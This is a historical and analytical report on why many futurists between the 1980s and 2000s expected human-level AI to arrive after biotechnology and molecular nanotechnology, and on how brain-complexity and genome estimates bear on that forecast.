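# Why human-level AI was expected to arrive after biotechnology and nanotechnology

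## The argument and the technologies it puts in order

Between the 1980s and the 2000s, many writers on future technology expected mature biotechnology to arrive first or nearly first, followed by molecular nanotechnology and then human-level AI. Mature biotechnology means broad engineering control of living cells and bodies. Molecular nanotechnology means manufacturing that places atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. Human-level AI means a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do. These writers expected AI last mainly because the human brain looked more complex than anything else engineers were proposing to build. This report calls that reasoning the ordering argument.

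In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) thought engineers could probably build basic replicators, machines that make copies of themselves, "long before an AI can be built". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) also expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI if nobody intervened. He feared that people would then destroy humanity with weapons made from it, so his plan was to try to get AI built first.

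### Strong and weak senses

Each of the three names referred to both a grand project and much more modest work already under way. The ordering argument is about the grand projects.

The ambitious version of nanotechnology comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* (1986). He distinguished bulk technology, which handles atoms in large groups and includes everything from chipped flint to silicon chips, from molecular technology, which would handle them individually. The central machine of molecular technology is the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that builds other things, including copies of itself, with atomic precision. Under the control of a program, an assembler would repeatedly bring a small reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece and let a bond form there. Drexler's model was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by following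 instructions in a strand of RNA. A ribosome can only add amino acids to a chain, while an assembler would add many kinds of molecule almost anywhere on a solid object. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

The word "nanotechnology" soon came to cover less ambitious work. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* described Drexler's self-replicating machines, as well as nanoscale structures with useful properties and the large government budgets for researching them. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, an essay on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, noted that the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defined the term loosely enough to include existing computer hardware.

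Biotechnology in the weak sense already had products when Drexler wrote. Eli Lilly was selling human insulin made by bacteria, and genetic engineers had programmed other bacteria to make growth hormone and rennin, an enzyme used in cheesemaking. Each of these is a single protein that already existed in nature. Mature biotechnology would mean redesigning cells and bodies more or less at will, which was still far off. Biochemists in 1986 could write a DNA sequence and get a cell to make the corresponding protein, but even for a single protein, they mostly could not work out which sequence would give it the shape needed for the job they had in mind.

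AI in the weak sense meant programs for particular tasks, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The boundary of the word kept moving. Bradbury (2000), in *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, a post to a futurist mailing list, passed on the observation that once programmers know how to do something, people stop calling it AI. The strong sense is human-level AI, and a machine can qualify whether or not it resembles a brain inside. Writers of the period discussed two special routes to it:

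- Brain emulation means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. Early writers call it uploading.
- A seed AI is a program, at first less capable than a person, that is meant to improve its own design. Each improvement should leave it better able to make the next one.

A writer can put the technologies in any order by mixing different senses of the terms. Insulin made by bacteria was on sale years before Deep Blue played Kasparov, but that comparison covers only one protein and one game.

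### The argument in five steps

No single text sets out the whole ordering argument. Assembled from several, it runs like this:

1. Human-level AI must match the brain.
2. The brain is more complex than a cell or an assembler.
3. Engineers build simpler things first.
4. Engineers can match the brain in only two ways. They can copy it, which takes nanotechnology's instruments and computers, or they can write it out by hand, which takes huge teams of programmers.
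5. So human-level AI comes last.

Freitas and Merkle present steps 2, 3 and 5, but they do not discuss the two routes in step 4 or treat biotechnology as a stage. Yudkowsky's plan contains the programming half of step 4, the claim that a true mind is too complex for any one project with realistic funding. The copying half appears in mailing-list debates. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) held that uploading requires "either a huge lab or nanotechnology". The five steps are therefore a reconstruction, and it would be unfair to attribute all of them to any one of these people.

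Step 1 is true by definition if "match" means equal performance. But Step 2 is about structure, so the argument works only if equal performance requires roughly equal complexity. Drexler's discussion of proteins gives a reason to doubt that. He pointed out that predicting how a natural protein folds is a scientific problem, while designing a protein that folds predictably is an engineering problem. Natural proteins didn't have to be easy to predict, but a designer can pick ones that are. Similarly, engineers might find a design that does the brain's work and is much easier to build than the brain. The relevant evidence is how engineers get human-level performance out of machines and how much of the brain's structure they have to reproduce to do it.

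Estimates of complexity bear on step 2. Freitas and Merkle estimated that human-level intelligence needed many orders of magnitude more memory and processing power than replicators. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether one counts the information needed to produce a brain or the information it holds after decades of learning. The replicator figures are also uncertain, since nobody had built an assembler and its complexity had to be estimated from paper designs.

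Freitas and Merkle supported step 3 with an analogy to evolution. The first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, and human-level intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the early replicators were living things and evolution never produced an assembler of Drexler's kind. Drexler argued that life had no real opportunity to develop an alternative to its protein machinery because it cannot shut down to replace it. If assemblers ever arrive, they will have come after human intelligence, the opposite of the order the analogy is supposed to support.

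A more general problem with step 3 is that it puts every technology on one scale of difficulty. Protein chemists and programmers work in parallel, so a complex project with plenty of money and quick experiments can finish before a simpler one that has neither. Yudkowsky thought AI was comparatively easy to invest in and to speed up, and his plan depended on that. The natural test is the order in which the technologies actually arrived, provided one compares them all in their strong senses.

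A commenter in a later forum thread, *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, also applied step 3 to biotechnology, conjecturing that synthetic biology is so simple and AI so complex that engineered viruses would threaten humanity much earlier. The commenter used arithmetic to show why the order could matter even when two dangers are equally bad. If each would cause extinction with probability 0.9 on its own, the first to arrive contributes 0.9 to the total probability of extinction. The second can act only in the remaining tenth of cases, so it contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

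Step 4 seems the most vulnerable of the five because it allows only two routes, and a seed AI fits neither well. Its programmers would write a starting point and leave much of the remaining design work to the program, so we could not infer the number of programmers needed from the size of the finished mind. A program that acquires most of its knowledge by learning raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky himself moved in this direction. After the Singularity Institute, his research organisation, was founded in July 2000, he added a note to his plan that a better understanding of seed AI might cut the resources required. A private research team would now do the work he had previously assigned to an entire industry.

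The copying half of step 4 also had critics. Bradbury could imagine reading a brain's connections with very fine tissue slicers and electron microscopes, without "real" nanotechnology. Hanson (2000), in a reply under the same title, thought somebody would probably produce a single upload for less than a billion dollars well before advanced nanotechnology arrived. Progress in brain mapping is the evidence on copying, and the record of large software projects and machine learning is the evidence on programming.

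### "Never" and "last"

The argument concludes that human-level AI will arrive after nanotechnology. People often shorten it to the claim that the brain is too complex for engineers to match, which, taken literally, means that human-level AI will never arrive.

A toy model makes the difference clearer. Let C(t) be what engineers are able to build at time t, and suppose C(t) rises over time. Each technology has a difficulty D, and it arrives when C(t) reaches D. There are then two separate claims one could make about AI:

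- **Very hard.** D is larger for AI than for nanotechnology, but C(t) gets there eventually. AI comes last.
- **Too complex to match.** C(t) stays below AI's D forever. AI never comes.

The ordering argument relies on the weaker claim, "very hard", together with steps 3 and 4. According to step 3, the difficulty causes a delay. According to step 4, the delay ends because nanotechnology or a big enough programming effort eventually raises C(t) to the required level.

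The claim that human-level AI would never arrive was also hard to defend for anyone who accepted the case for assemblers. Drexler argued that physics permits molecular machines because cells already contain them, and he rejected the idea that life contains some special magic. By the same reasoning, the brain is a physical object whose existence shows that physics permits human-level intelligence. That does not show that engineers can build such an intelligence, or how long it would take them.

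Some writers declined to predict which technology would come first. In a column from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a group who described themselves as experts on nanotechnology and not on AI said they were confident that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was on its way, but could not tell "how soon, if ever" a synthetic brain would reach human-equivalent cognition. They were more confident about their own field, but that is not strictly a forecast that nanotechnology would come first.

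Expecting a technology last also calls for a different response than expecting it never, because extra money and effort can move it up the order but would be wasted on something impossible. Yudkowsky's plan put nanotechnology at about 2010 and AI at about 2020 if work continued at its current pace, and he proposed to close the gap by speeding up AI. Each date assumed that none of the other technologies had arrived yet. This assumption matters a lot because the arrival of one technology could shorten the wait for another. If C(t) jumps when assemblers appear, human-level AI could be last by only a few years. Yudkowsky expected a similar effect for uploading, which he put at about four years after nanotechnology, or around 2040 without it.

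### How one technology was to lead to the next

Biotechnology was expected to give engineers the first tools for nanotechnology, which would then give them the tools for AI.

Drexler described how the first link would work. A gene synthesis machine adds nucleotides, the letters of DNA, one at a time to spell out a chosen sequence. Enzymes borrowed from bacteria cut and join the pieces into working genes. Ribosomes inside a bacterium then build the protein that each gene describes. If engineers design several proteins with matching shapes and sticky patches, the proteins will bump into each other in water and lock together into a machine, much as the parts of the T4 virus do in a test tube. Protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or get too hot, so engineers would use them to build machines from tougher materials. Some of those machines would be assemblers.

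This plan was already old when the book appeared. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* traces it to a 1981 paper in which Drexler proposed starting with redesigned proteins and reaching general atom-by-atom construction over several generations of machines. Bradbury connected the two fields even more closely, calling biotechnology a limited subset of nanotechnology.

Drexler's route to nanotechnology starts from gene synthesis and protein design but does not require broad control over cells and bodies, so it does not show that *mature* biotechnology comes first. Mature biotechnology might even depend on nanotechnology. In his foreword to Drexler's book, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky looked forward to tiny devices that would travel along capillaries and repair living cells, which would be mature biotechnology achieved through nanotechnology. The case for putting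 mature biotechnology first therefore has to rely on steps 2 and 3 and argue that controlling cells is simpler than building assemblers.

The second link, from nanotechnology to AI, has two parts, the first of which is computing power. A nanocomputer is a proposed computer with molecular-scale parts. Drexler calculated that even a purely mechanical one, with a billion bytes of storage, would fit in a box about the size of a bacterium, and Minsky imagined intelligent machines made from trillions of such processors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he had until recently expected progress in computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010, but that advances in molecular electronics had changed his mind. He now thought that by 2030 engineers could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he considered enough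 for the intelligent robots that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted. Yudkowsky suggested designing a "brute force" seed AI in advance and running it once nanocomputers existed. It would use their computing power to search through many more possibilities, which would make up for its lack of intelligence.

The other part is instruments for scanning the brain. Drexler's disassembler would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record each layer it removed. Used on a brain, it could provide the detailed map that an emulation needs.

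The chain and the complexity argument are separate reasons for the same order, and either could fail without the other. If human-level AI depends on nanocomputers or disassemblers, it has to come after them, however simple a mind turns out to be. If they would only help, the chain doesn't settle the order, and only the complexity argument supports it. Brown (2000), writing in the same exchange as Hanson, took the softer view that uploading did not in principle require nanotechnology, but that simple forms of it would very likely be available first. He thought the order of AI, nanotechnology and the other technologies was uncertain, and that whichever came early would heavily influence what followed.

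Fabulich (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, reversed the second link because he thought that useful nanotechnology would need AI. He observed that builders already had robot arms but still could not give a robot a pile of steel and a set of blueprints and get a skyscraper. In his view, an assembler would leave them in the same position at a smaller scale, because they would still lack the intelligence to direct the manipulators. He agreed that uploading would almost certainly need nanotechnology. The evidence relevant to this dispute is how much each field has sped up the others in practice.

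## What writers on nanotechnology and AI said about the order

### Drexler's two kinds of AI

In the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, after making his case for assemblers, Drexler divided AI into two kinds. Technical AI would deal with the physical world. Its programs would design machines and check the designs, which he called automated engineering, and eventually do scientific research. Social AI would deal with human minds. A program would need it to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Drexler thought technical AI might be easier to build, because a program that passes for human must imitate human knowledge as well as be intelligent. Human-level AI falls somewhere between the two. It needs more than engineering skill, because some of a person's intellectual work involves dealing with other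 people, but it doesn't have to pass for human.

He expected technical AI to develop alongside molecular technology. Engineers would design molecular machines with better design programs, which they could develop without assemblers. So a good part of what people in 1986 called AI would arrive before or with nanotechnology.

Drexler was much more reluctant to forecast the rest of AI. He thought he could project assemblers with some confidence because chemists already knew the relevant laws, so building them would take design work but no new science. He put real AI "beyond firm projection" because programming it would take new scientific discoveries about intelligence. Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer who had known Drexler since they were both graduate students, wrote in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that predicting new engineering is relatively safe, while new science is completely unpredictable.

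This is a claim about confidence at least as much as about sequence. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks assemblers will arrive 20 to 40 years from now and AI 5 to 105 years from now, with every year in each range equally likely and the two dates independent. The forecaster is far surer about when assemblers will arrive, but still gives AI a one-in-four chance of arriving first. If the range for AI is 5 to 55 years, that chance rises to one in two, though the forecaster is still surer about assemblers.

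Drexler's view also implies a partial order. He thought that engineers with assemblers could build a working imitation of the brain's circuits without understanding how those circuits produce thought. This was the only route to AI that he was willing to project, and it required nanotechnology. If other approaches failed, AI would therefore arrive some time after assemblers, but programmers might achieve it sooner.

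In his foreword to the book, Minsky, a longtime AI researcher, similarly distinguished hardware from understanding. He wrote that people could assemble intelligent machines "once we learned how to do it", but didn't say when that would be. He also warned that nobody can predict technology in detail more than about half a century ahead, and compared such forecasts to a tall, thin tower that needs several supports at every level.

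Toth-Fejel later took a job in AI and criticised Drexler's forecasts about it. He recalled that Drexler "backed down from it, a little", but we have only his account of that conversation. He concluded that nobody can forecast AI, because understanding intelligence requires new science, but that making an atom-for-atom copy of a person is an engineering problem. Someone who reasons this way could easily end up expecting nanotechnology first, because the only artificial mind they feel able to forecast is a copy, and making the copy requires assemblers.

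Toth-Fejel also had a reason to doubt that assemblers were the easy part. He wrote that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one. Some scholars said building one was too simple to be worth doing, but the specialists in robotics laboratories seemed to agree that it was very difficult.

### Forecasts from computer power

A second group of writers forecast AI without asking when assemblers would arrive. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist, said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the term to mean the creation of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect. Vinge (2010) stood by the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*.

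In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the science writer Damien Broderick (2001) reported the reasoning Vinge gave to a meeting of computing professionals in 1995. Vinge conceded that every technology eventually stops improving, but said that a new one usually takes over as the old one levels off, so overall progress continues. He expected computing to keep to its trend for another three decades. People disagreed about how much computing a mind needs. Optimists thought that machines a hundred or a thousand times better than those of 1995 would be enough, while people who believed that the brain does much of its processing inside individual cells thought it would take a millionfold improvement.

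Those estimates are very far apart, but steady doubling of computer power puts the dates they imply much closer together. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, and a millionfold gain takes about twenty, or 30 years. Someone who underestimates the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand is therefore wrong about the date by only 15 years. In the ordering argument, the brain's complexity is a reason for a long delay, but at this rate even an enormous difference in complexity would delay the hardware by a fairly short time.

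Vinge also addressed the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics in neurons, which no ordinary computer could reproduce. He replied that if the process is physical, engineers can learn to reproduce it too, though it might take them extra decades.

Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published similar forecasts in 1998. Each estimated the brain's processing power, compared it with the trend in computers, and concluded that adequate hardware was at most a few decades away. Bostrom expected research on the brain to supply much of the software. This was the weakest part of the case, since even a fast enough computer would need the right software to be intelligent.

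These three disputed a premise of the ordering argument, that engineers can match the brain only by waiting for nanotechnology or by hiring huge teams of programmers. They did not go so far as to predict that AI would arrive before nanotechnology. Their curves did not specify what kind of computer would continue the trend once silicon chips stopped improving, and that computer could have been a product of nanotechnology. Broderick reported Vinge's reasoning sympathetically but still thought that AI "might very well require nanotech", or else a thorough command of biology from DNA upward.

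### Yudkowsky's forecast and his wish

By the end of the 1990s, people on futurist mailing lists were arguing about the order because they thought lives depended on it. In one of several scenarios Brown described in January 1999, automated engineering was much easier than nanotechnology and arrived well before it, leading to a nanotechnological doomsday. In another, the two were about equally difficult and developed together, leading to a rapid Singularity. Yudkowsky, who thought nanotechnology would start out crude, replied that he would swap the endings. If automated engineering came first, he argued, nanotechnology would be extremely powerful from the start, and whoever had it could take over without much of a fight. If the two developed together, several rivals would have crude nanotechnology at the same time and would go to war with half-finished weapons.

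In Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, from the following year, the forecast (nanotechnology first) and the wish (AI first) point in opposite directions.

Yudkowsky based his forecast on experts' guesses about nanotechnology, including a date Drexler had given a magazine in 1995. He chose an earlier date because of recent laboratory results and large new investments. Researchers had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms and had made chemical bonds by mechanical manipulation, which people had still been arguing about a few years before. He thought nanotechnology might have too much of a head start. He described his figures for AI and the other technologies as best guesses and mostly left out how he had reached them. The complexity of the mind had little to do with his forecast, though it was his reason for recruiting a whole industry of programmers.

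The wish came from fear of war. Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could, keep it from everyone else, and use it for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside them tried to seize control. He thought the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons helped explain why the Cold War never turned nuclear, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. Deliberate war worried him more than "grey goo", the accidental release of replicators that consume everything around them. He did not claim to know how events would unfold. His forecast has a serious gap because, as he wrote, he couldn't find an account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage or how long each stage would last.

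He also didn't expect nanotechnology to make people wise enough in time to handle it. Upgrading a brain would require machines that work safely inside a living body. Those are much harder to build than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would come first.

His method of planning kept the forecast and the wish apart. A planner lists the possible futures F, estimates the probability of each one given an action A, and weights each by its value:

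value of A = Σ P(F given A) × V(F)

In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with probability 0.30 and to the Singularity with probability 0.50. Another action lowers these to 0.20 and 0.45. He didn't assign values to the futures, but if the war is worth 0, the Singularity 1, and anything else u, the first action is worth 0.50 + 0.20u and the second 0.45 + 0.35u. The second is then better whenever u is greater than one third. The choice depends on how much each action shifts the probabilities, so a person who expects nanotechnology to arrive before AI can still have good reason to work on AI if that work shifts them enough.

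Yudkowsky thought it equally possible that both fields would move more slowly, but said that nobody could count on the extra time. His plan therefore had to allow for the earliest dates, which makes it sound more certain about nanotechnology than his forecast was. In case nanotechnology did come first, he proposed designing space stations in advance so that some people would survive, and storing AI research where it could outlast a nuclear war. He also warned people who preferred uploading not to sabotage AI projects, because infighting would make war more likely.

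### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy's April 2000 essay in *Wired* made the three technologies famous as a set, but it doesn't rank them. The line under the title lists robotics, then genetic engineering, then nanotechnology. Later he writes "genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics", which he shortens to GNR. When he discusses them one by one, he starts with robots again and ends with nanotechnology.

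He grouped the three technologies because they share a danger, so his argument does not depend on the order in which they arrive. An engineered organism, a molecular machine or an intelligent robot could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and protected information, but a small group with the right knowledge might be able to misuse any of these three.

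Readers can still piece together a sequence from scattered remarks in Joy's essay. Genetic engineering was already well along, and the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release. Joy thought the breakthrough that would lead to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He never compared these dates, and the last two could easily overlap.

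His confidence in nanotechnology had also changed quickly. He worried about its dangers at a conference in 1989, but conversations with physicists then persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind again in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He had been sceptical of AI for most of his career, having designed microprocessors and written widely used software without ever feeling that he was building anything intelligent. The prospect of much faster hardware changed his view, though he still thought engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

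Kurzweil used the same initials in 2005 and treated the list as a sequence. He described three overlapping revolutions, beginning with genetics, which was already under way. Nanotechnology would come next and let people rebuild their bodies and brains beyond the limits of biology. The third, robotics, would matter most. By robotics he meant AI more intelligent than humans, with or without a body. He expected each revolution to help with the dangers of the one before. Nanotechnology would protect people from engineered viruses, and AI would protect them from runaway replicators, but he saw no equally obvious protection against a hostile AI.

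In Kurzweil's account, the overlap between nanotechnology and AI matters more than their order. He wrote that a superhuman AI could solve any remaining design problems with assemblers, and that nanotechnology could provide the computers and brain scans that AI needed. He found both arguments logical and expected each field to help the other throughout. He then predicted that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive about four years before AI. His arguments don't explain this gap, since they support either order equally well, and four years is a small difference between forecasts made two decades ahead.

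When Kurzweil called biotechnology a bridge to nanotechnology, he meant that better medicine would keep people alive until nanotechnology could do more for them. His reason for putting biotechnology first was not that nanotechnology had to be built from it. Freitas and Merkle had argued the previous year that replicators are simpler than minds and so will come sooner, which is much closer to the ordering argument than anything in Kurzweil's sequence.

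At about the same time, the well-known AI developer Doug Lenat was as optimistic about AI as others were about nanotechnology. His company, Cycorp, was building Cyc, a system that stored common-sense knowledge as logical statements. He told *New Scientist* that he expected a singularity in less than ten years, because Cyc had about three million statements and was nearly ready to start collecting knowledge for itself. The IEET column that reported his prediction put molecular manufacturing on the same ten-year timescale.

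### Hall puts AI first

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote the nanotechnology book *Nanofuture*, reversed the usual order. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, a letter to members of the Foresight Institute, he expected the breakthrough in AI within the next decade and the one in nanotechnology in the decade after that. Drexler had founded the institute to prepare society for nanotechnology, so Hall, writing for it, had no obvious reason to play down the technology's prospects. The letter is undated, but it mentions that a conference series on artificial general intelligence was entering its second year, which suggests the end of 2008. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, evidently also by Hall, gives the same order. It looks back 20 years to the institute's first conference, held in 1989, so it probably dates from 2009.

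Hall thought both fields had started with an ambitious goal, attracted money, and then drifted into useful applications that did little to advance that goal. His example was the satellite navigation unit, which plans routes about as well as a good human navigator and would have astonished an AI researcher of the 1960s, but doesn't help its owner build the next intelligent device. A chess program doesn't help either, because its programmers worked out the skill and put it in, whereas a person learns it. He thought both fields lacked autogeny, his term for a system's ability to help produce its own successors. An AI that could acquire new skills would have it, and so would molecular machinery that could build more molecular machinery.

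Autogeny explains why Hall expected sudden change once either field succeeded, but not why AI should succeed first. The closest he came to giving a reason was to remark that software can already support some autogeny at levels well short of true AI. Biotechnology has an even better start by the same standard, as he noted, since living things reproduce. In the letter he said he was going "out on a limb", and in the later essay he credited his ordering to "futurist's intuition".

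The later essay also said that Drexler's prediction of technical AI had come true so early that people took it for granted. Nobody could design a modern engineered system with pencil and paper any more. At Rutgers University in the 1990s, the author had written a program that designed a processor from a description of its instructions, and people were already starting to call such work design automation instead of AI. If it counts as technical AI, one of Drexler's two kinds of AI came well ahead of assemblers, though it was still far from a machine that could do all of a person's intellectual work.

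Like Yudkowsky, Hall hoped that AI would come first. He saw some truth in the comparison, sometimes made by opponents of powerful technologies, to loaded guns in the hands of children. He thought nanotechnology could easily leave the world with new weapons and no new factories, but AI could give the children "an adult" if its builders got it right. Hall also expected AI to come first, while Yudkowsky did not. Wishful thinking therefore can't explain Yudkowsky's forecast, which counts slightly in its favour, although fear can distort a forecast too.

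### How common the view was

Of the writers discussed so far, Yudkowsky, Freitas and Merkle, and Kurzweil clearly forecast that nanotechnology would arrive before AI, though Kurzweil expected it only slightly earlier. Drexler and the IEET writers did not commit to a firm order, Joy gave a list, and Hall and Fabulich put AI first. Of these writers, only Kurzweil set out the full sequence, starting with mature biotechnology.

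These people also read and knew one another, so their agreement counts for less than the same number of independent opinions would. Yudkowsky took a date from Drexler. Joy became alarmed after meeting Kurzweil and reading part of his next book, and then went back to Drexler's book. Toth-Fejel had been running into Drexler since the 1970s. They still never settled the order, and the Foresight Institute's essay calls nanotechnology versus AI a "perennial question" at the institute's meetings.

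Some evidence comes from people outside the circle. Broderick described a year-long US Air Force study from 1996 that imagined the world of 2025. More than 200 people took part, another 2,000 or so contributed over the internet, and the planners took advice on nanotechnology. They produced six scenarios, and by his account none included a truly discontinuous technology. The most futuristic had powerful computers, biotechnology, artificial organs and virtual reality. That loosely fits the idea that biotechnology comes first, but the planners didn't rank AI and nanotechnology, and they left out the strong versions of both. Scenarios also aren't forecasts, and Broderick, who expected much more change than the Air Force did, thought these were timid.

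He also had the impression that many scientists considered near-term nanotechnology only a little more respectable than parapsychology. Joy's physicists were doubtful too. Hall passed on a report from Ben Goertzel, a leading advocate of artificial general intelligence, that people at mainstream AI meetings no longer laughed him off the stage. If they had been laughing until about 2008, many AI researchers probably didn't expect human-level AI any time soon, and would have put it last on their own lists or left it off. But they didn't necessarily accept the ordering argument, because they could easily have dismissed assemblers as well.

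These are anecdotes, so we can't use them to estimate what percentage of people held each view. A useful survey would have had to ask the same people about both human-level AI and molecular nanotechnology, in the strong sense of each, and let them answer "never" to either. A poll about AI alone would show how distant it seemed, but not whether the respondents expected assemblers any sooner. Judging by these texts, many people in one small, vocal group expected nanotechnology before AI, especially between about 1999 and 2005, though others in the group disagreed.

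## Estimates of how complex a brain is and what they show

Checking whether a brain is more complex than an assembler requires numerical estimates for both. Freitas and Merkle made these in a short section of their 2004 book about replicators and AI, comparing how many bits each would have to store and how many operations a second each would have to perform.

They put the description of a replicator at no more than 10² to 10¹² bits, an enormous range because it covers tiny self-copying computer programs as well as living things and proposed machines. For the brain, they collected other people's estimates, and the central ones ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, assuming that each synapse (a connection between two neurons) stores about one bit. They estimated that matching a human brain's computing would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. An artificial red blood cell might need only about 10³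 operations a second, fewer than an old Apple II could perform, and even a machine that repaired cells from the inside would need at most about 10⁹.

Freitas and Merkle based their forecast that replicators would come first on these gaps. Most of their section, though, is about whether a replicator would have an AI on board. They thought it wouldn't unless its designers deliberately included one, because an AI would make the machine much harder to build and more dangerous. The estimates support this conclusion well, but they support the forecast only if a system that needs more bits and operations also takes engineers longer to develop.

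### Two kinds of bits

The replicator figures are specifications. A specification is the information needed to produce a system. The brain figures are contents, meaning the information a brain holds after decades of growing and learning. Sorting Freitas and Merkle's numbers this way changes how the comparison looks:

| What they counted | Bits | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest self-copying programs | 16 to 808 | Specification |
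| Replicators of all kinds | 10² to 10¹² | Specification |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 6 × 10⁹ | Specification |
| Human genome, compressed | under 10⁸ | Specification |
| What a person can consciously recall | 1.6 × 10⁹ | Contents |
| Synapses of a brain, at one bit each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | Contents |
| Everything a brain takes in over a lifetime | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | Contents |

Freitas and Merkle used the human genome as an example of a replicator to show how short a replicator's description can be. But the genome also specifies how to grow a brain, so by their figures, specifying something with human-level intelligence takes under 10⁸ bits. That is well inside the range for replicators and about one ten-thousandth of its upper limit.

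Freitas and Merkle knew the difference between a specification and a full record. They measured the mind by its contents, but elsewhere in the book they measured the human body by its specification, which they put at just under 10¹⁰ bits, "excluding data content of brain". A full record of the body's structure would be 11 to 19 orders of magnitude larger, and they treated that gap as redundancy.

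Kurzweil used nearly the same numbers but drew a different conclusion. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes and the brain's wiring data at a million times more. That makes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bits of wiring, in the middle of Freitas and Merkle's range. He concluded that the brain's initial design was not extremely complex, so the disagreement is over whether the genome or the wiring measures how much engineers would have to design.

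How much information an engineer must supply depends on how they plan to build the mind. Copying a particular brain requires capturing its contents. Building a machine that learns requires a specification and something to learn from. Writing a mind out by hand requires putting in the knowledge too, though perhaps only the useful part. Minsky's estimates are for this last case. Freitas and Merkle repeat a claim, which the astronomer Carl Sagan attributed to Minsky, that a million bits might be enough for a true intellect if they were "all in the right place". Minsky didn't remember saying this, but pointed to a passage he had published in 1968. In it he guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence.

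By 2004 two projects, Lenat's Cyc and Push Singh's OpenMind Commonsense, had each collected about a million entries of commonsense knowledge. Minsky now suspected that a person might need 10 to 100 million. He thought that at a few hundred bits per entry, a mind might fit on a 700-megabyte CD. As a check, he noted that psychologists had never found anyone who could store more than one or two items a second in long-term memory. Such a CD holds 5.6 × 10⁹ bits, so by this estimate even the contents of a mind fall within the replicator range.

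Freitas and Merkle answered that replicators would still be three to five orders of magnitude simpler than a mind, even if a mind took only a million bits. They got this range by comparing the mind with self-copying programs of 16 to 808 bits. Those programs are poor stand-ins for an assembler because they run on a computer that somebody has already built.

### Redoing the genome estimate

The 10⁸ bits cover the whole body. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Human-level software crossover date*, a mailing-list post, tried to isolate the brain's share. He supposed that 2% of the genome is useful and that 30% of the useful part specifies the brain:

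3 billion base pairs × 0.02 × 0.30 ≈ 20 million base pairs

A base pair can be any of four letters, so it carries two bits, and 20 million base pairs carry about 5 megabytes. Yudkowsky guessed that the cerebral cortex has some 25,000 working parts and divided the 5 megabytes among them, which gave about 200 bytes each. He then used the number of parts to estimate how much programming an equivalent system would take.

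Biologists now think that considerably more than 2% of the genome matters, largely because of how much of it has changed little during evolution. Ponting (2023) explains in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* that species tend to keep the bases that are important to their survival, while the rest mutate freely over tens or hundreds of millions of years. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014) puts the constrained portion at 253 million base pairs, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2% of the genome. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, worked mainly from genetic differences among living people and estimated that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins, which makes up nearly all of the genome. A comparison of 240 mammals, used in *Leveraging Base Pair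 Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, found strong signs of constraint in 3.5% of the genome and at least some in about 13%.

With the 8.2% figure and Yudkowsky's 30%, the sum becomes:

253 million base pairs × 0.30 × 2 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 19 megabytes

That is about four times his result. The 13% figure would give roughly 30 megabytes. *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover* reports that ENCODE, a large project that catalogued biochemical activity in human DNA, called 80.4% of the genome functional, which would give about 190 megabytes. Few evolutionary biologists would use the 80.4% figure here, because critics think such activity can be noise or an artefact of the experiment, as *Genomic indicators of gene function* notes.

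The 30% is the weakest number in the calculation. Yudkowsky gave no source for it, and if the brain takes half of the useful genome, as Kurzweil supposed, the estimate rises from 19 megabytes to 32. But no plausible correction would put the brain's specification outside the replicator range, which extends to 125,000 megabytes. The newer figures suggest that Freitas and Merkle compressed the genome too far, unless the conserved sequence is very repetitive. At two bits each, 253 million base pairs come to 5 × 10⁸ bits, which is about five times their limit but still only 1/20,000 of the lowest of their synapse-based figures.

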